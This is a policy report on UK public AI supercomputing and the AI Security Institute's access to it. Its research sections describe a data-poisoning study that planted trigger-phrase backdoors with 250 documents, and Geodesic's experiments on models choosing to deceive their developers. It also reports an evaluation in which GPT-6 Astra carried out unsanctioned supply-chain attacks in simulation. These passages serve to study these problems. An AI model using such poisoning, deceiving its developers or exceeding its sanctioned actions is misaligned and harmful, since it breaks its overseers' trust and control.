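In its roadmap of July 2025, less than a year after the cuts, DSIT pledged over £1 billion for an even larger expansion. It plans to increase the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOP/s by 2030, using both dedicated supercomputers and commercial cloud services. A resource of that size would need about 109,000 GPUs like those in Bristol, or fewer if the chips were newer. Spending is due to rise gradually, exceeding £300 million in 2029, so much of the capacity may arrive late in that period. The roadmap also projects that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold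 by the end of the decade. If that is roughly right, a public resource 20 times its current size will still fall further behind the companies.

The first addition was Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to Dawn that Cambridge launched in June 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* had given spring as the target date. Zenith uses AMD GPUs, so the AIRR now has chips from three manufacturers. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports that Zenith has six times Dawn's performance. In 2025, insideHPC put Isambard-AI and Dawn together at 23 AI exaFLOP/s, which implies about 2 for Dawn. If the sixfold increase applies to the same measure, Zenith adds about 12, and the AIRR has reached less than a tenth of its 2030 target.

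The larger machines are still years away. In June 2026, the government also announced a £750 million AI supercomputer that will join the AIRR in 2030 (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). Ministers had already revived the Edinburgh project in 2025 as a general research machine costing up to £750 million. They planned to open it in 2027, but in autumn 2026 its operator, EPCC, was still choosing a supplier and expected the service to begin in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

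London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to approach the limit as the government gave start-ups more computing time. By December 2026 Isambard-AI was running at over 90% of capacity, according to Olson. McIntosh-Smith's team wants to build a larger successor in the field opposite, where it has secured access to ten times as much electricity, but it does not yet have the money.

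## Who gets time on the machines, and what has AISI done with them?

AISI was promised special access to the AIRR in 2023, but it is unclear how much computing time it receives. AISI researchers credited Isambard-AI in a 2025 study of data poisoning, although the study's largest experiments probably ran elsewhere. AISI also gave time on the machine to an outside group, Geodesic Research, which used it to study how training affects a model's behaviour. Universities are the heaviest users of the AIRR, and by mid-2026 start-ups had asked for more time than Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

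### The terms of AISI's access

The UK government promised the Taskforce priority access in November 2023, but did not set a number of GPU-hours or explain whose work would have to wait. The grant letter for Isambard-AI is weaker still. Under its schedule, published by the University of Bristol, the machine is to support research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies, including the Taskforce. Safety comes first in the list, but the schedule does not reserve any time for it.

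The schedule takes its definition of "research" from the Frascati Manual, a set of international guidelines for measuring research and development. The definition generally excludes routine testing. AISI could reasonably argue that its evaluations qualify, since it has to invent many of its methods, but the definition fits training experiments and interpretability work better than it fits the regular testing of new models.

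DSIT made a different promise in its 2025 roadmap, to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that backs British AI start-ups. Dedicated access means setting aside part of the machine for a team, whereas priority moves the team to the front of the queue. Dedicated access may be more useful when the machine is busy, depending on how much is set aside. But AISI now shares the guarantee with a body whose start-ups want the same GPUs.

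AISI's share of the time is hard to estimate. Salmon's summary of the London Economics evaluation reports 414 university projects at 43 institutions but has no figure for AISI. In 2024, when only the first phase of Isambard-AI and part of Dawn were available, three of the more than 20 early projects were AISI's, but the number of projects is a poor guide to the amount of time used. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes an air pollution project that needed eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours, and a language project that has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours.

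How soon AISI gets computing time matters, as well as how much it gets. Supercomputing centres have traditionally invited applications once a year, and a question about a new AI model may be out of date by the next round. In a talk on the AIRR, Alam (2025) described a goal of giving researchers access within days or weeks of having an idea. Staff who allocate time can assign projects to either Dawn or Isambard-AI through a single online portal. AISI appears to be able to allocate some time itself, since it has granted time to researchers outside government.

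### The data-poisoning study

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there that create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

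Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison models of different sizes. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

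The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

It is less clear how dangerous this is in practice. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and the team did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and a little further training on correct answers removed it almost completely.

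The 72 models were probably not trained in Bristol. Anthropic's own computers seem the most likely place, because Javier Rando, a researcher at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran that experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. For the language-switching experiments, the team used Baskerville, a supercomputer at the University of Birmingham. They also fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models through its API, on OpenAI's computers. Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team but don't say which experiment used the machine. That leaves a set of fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the most likely use of Isambard-AI. Even the largest of these, with about 100,000 short examples, would probably have taken only a few GPU-hours.

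The University of Bristol attributes the 250-document result to a "study using Isambard-AI". That is accurate for the study as a whole, but it probably overstates the machine's role in the main finding.

Isambard-AI could have handled the main experiment. At the training speed assumed earlier, all 72 models would take about 175,000 GPU-hours, which is 32 hours on the full machine but more than six weeks on the 168 GPUs of phase 1. The project may have used other computers partly because phase 2 arrived late, though Anthropic's role in the project would explain it just as well.

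### Geodesic Research's training experiments

Geodesic Research is a philanthropically funded safety group in Cambridge. Its work is better evidence of what AISI's access has made possible, because the researchers say where they got their computing time and, in one case, how much they used.

Geodesic's first study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), tested whether stories about dangerous AI make real models behave worse. The text used to train language models includes science fiction and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Geodesic trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different selections of text about AI. It trained one on the ordinary mixture and another on a version without discussion of misbehaving AI. For the other two, it added synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

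The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with a choice between two actions. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with positive examples. After Geodesic trained both models to act as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and adding them in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit. The examples also lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

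Multiple-choice answers from a small model are weak evidence of how a frontier model would act over a long task. But the experiment requires substantial computing power, because researchers can control all of a model's training data only by training it from scratch. Each model was trained on roughly 500 billion tokens, which would take about 14,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. Geodesic lacked the resources to repeat the training from different random starting points, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary by chance.

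The second study used much larger models but less computing time per run. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on data that teaches useful and harmful habits together, but want it to keep only the useful ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by adding a new token to the vocabulary of an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehaved only in a mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in its instructions, and checked whether the bad advice stopped when they removed the token. In some versions the advice was in German, verse or Shakespearean English, to test whether the model kept these harmless habits.

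The method partly worked. The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not the special documents. Its average rate of misbehaviour on six broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model kept the harmless styles to varying degrees.

However, a simpler technique called "inoculation prompting" did better. Developers tell the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, then leave out that instruction when people use it. This reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" also triggered the special mode without the token, raising the rate of risky advice to 51%. The method was unreliable on a model with 30 billion weights and had mixed results on one with 550 billion.

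These results are mostly discouraging but useful, since a company that tried the method on a single model might have concluded that it worked. O'Brien and colleagues found the weaknesses because they could vary the subject of the documents, the amount of data and the size of the model. They write that the work was possible only because AISI granted them time on Isambard-AI.

Each run of the 120-billion-weight model used 64 GPUs, just over 1% of the machine, for about 11 hours. At an assumed commercial price of $3 per GPU-hour, those 690 GPU-hours would cost around $2,000. Many research groups could afford one run, but dozens of runs, plus failed attempts and larger models, could easily cost too much for a small charity-funded team.

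AISI also tests companies' closed models, which neither study did. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Isambard-AI could have been used only for supporting tasks in that work. AISI may also use the public machines for work it keeps secret, particularly on national security, which would not appear in published papers.

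### Scientists and start-ups

Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users by the end of its first year, according to the University of Bristol. If all 5,448 GPUs ran without a break for a year, they would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours. The table compares several projects with that maximum. The first five figures come from the university and the last from O'Brien and colleagues.

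| Project | GPU-hours | Share of one year's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping air pollution | 384 | 0.0008% |
| Financial forecasting | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| Understanding human movement from video | 180,000 | 0.4% |
| Language models for Welsh and other British languages | Over 500,000 | Over 1% |
| Diagnosing dementia from blood samples | 1 million | 2.1% |
| One Geodesic run with a 120-billion-weight model | 690 | 0.0014% |

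Researchers and companies can apply through several routes. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop products. For bigger projects, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months. At the upper limit, 34 projects would use all of the machine's capacity for a year. A similar UKRI call for science projects offers up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn. These calls prioritise fields such as nuclear fusion, medical research and materials science.

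Start-ups have added the most pressure. By June 2026 they had asked for over 67 million GPU-hours, 40% more than Isambard-AI could theoretically supply in a year, even if universities and AISI got no time on it. The requests overstate need to some extent, because the time is free and applicants have little reason to ask for less than they might use. The government could also spread the work over several years or send some of it to other machines.

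The University of Bristol reports that every call for access has been oversubscribed, which seems to conflict with London Economics' finding that capacity was sufficient. Timing may explain this, since London Economics also saw demand approaching the limit. A call can also be oversubscribed while the machine has idle hours, if officials hold some time back or successful applicants are slow to start.

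Priority access took little time from other users while there was spare capacity. On a machine that is over 90% full, most of the hours AISI takes are hours someone else wanted. AISI may struggle to defend a large share because the benefits of its work are hard to count. In the London Economics survey, about two-fifths of users credited the AIRR with new innovations, products or services. Salmon cites a companion report that estimates a return of £6 per pound of public spending on AI compute. A safety experiment that helps a company avoid an accident may not appear in such figures.

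Forecasts of demand should be treated with some caution. The consultancy Technopolis put Britain's current demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national facilities meet around 15% of current demand. But 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, over 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply, so the two estimates probably use different measures. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey was likely to overrepresent people who already use national facilities, so the public share of all computing is almost certainly far below 15%.

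### Compute and credits from companies

British safety researchers still depend on companies, even when they use public machines. Geodesic ran its second study on Isambard-AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave the group API credits (prepaid allowances for using their models). The researchers used commercial models to help create the training documents and to judge the answers. For instance, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent examples of bad behaviour.

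These credits pose a modest risk to independence. Geodesic was testing a training method on Nvidia's open-weight model, so it was not evaluating either donor's product. The researchers could probably have replaced the commercial models with open-weight ones, perhaps with some loss of quality. They had already used an open-weight model, Hermes 4 70B, to write the documents.

Free access is a bigger problem when AISI tests the donor's own model. The company could make its model look less dangerous by limiting how many free tokens AISI gets. AISI could avoid this by buying the tokens with public money, as long as the company agreed to sell enough.

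AISI worked on the poisoning study with Anthropic, which had the staff and probably the computers to run an unusually large experiment, and which published a result that is uncomfortable for every developer, itself included. But an Anthropic researcher ran the main experiment, so outsiders would have to repeat the work to confirm it. AISI could now repeat it on Isambard-AI, using about as many GPU-hours as the University of Bristol's project on human movement.

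A larger contribution came in October 2026, when Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported that Nvidia was investing $250 million in British AI safety research. The sum is comparable to the £225 million the government had announced for Isambard-AI. The warning was that the investment could deepen Britain's reliance on American technology.

Nvidia has less direct interest in AISI's findings than OpenAI or Anthropic, since most of its money comes from selling chips. But it isn't neutral, because it develops its own models and its largest customers include the companies that build and run frontier models, so it would lose sales if safety concerns led governments to restrict training. The form of its support also matters, because a donor can't easily take back chips that a British university owns but can decline to renew credits or time on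 its own computers. The more researchers build their tools around Nvidia technology, the harder they will find it to move to the Intel and AMD machines in Cambridge.
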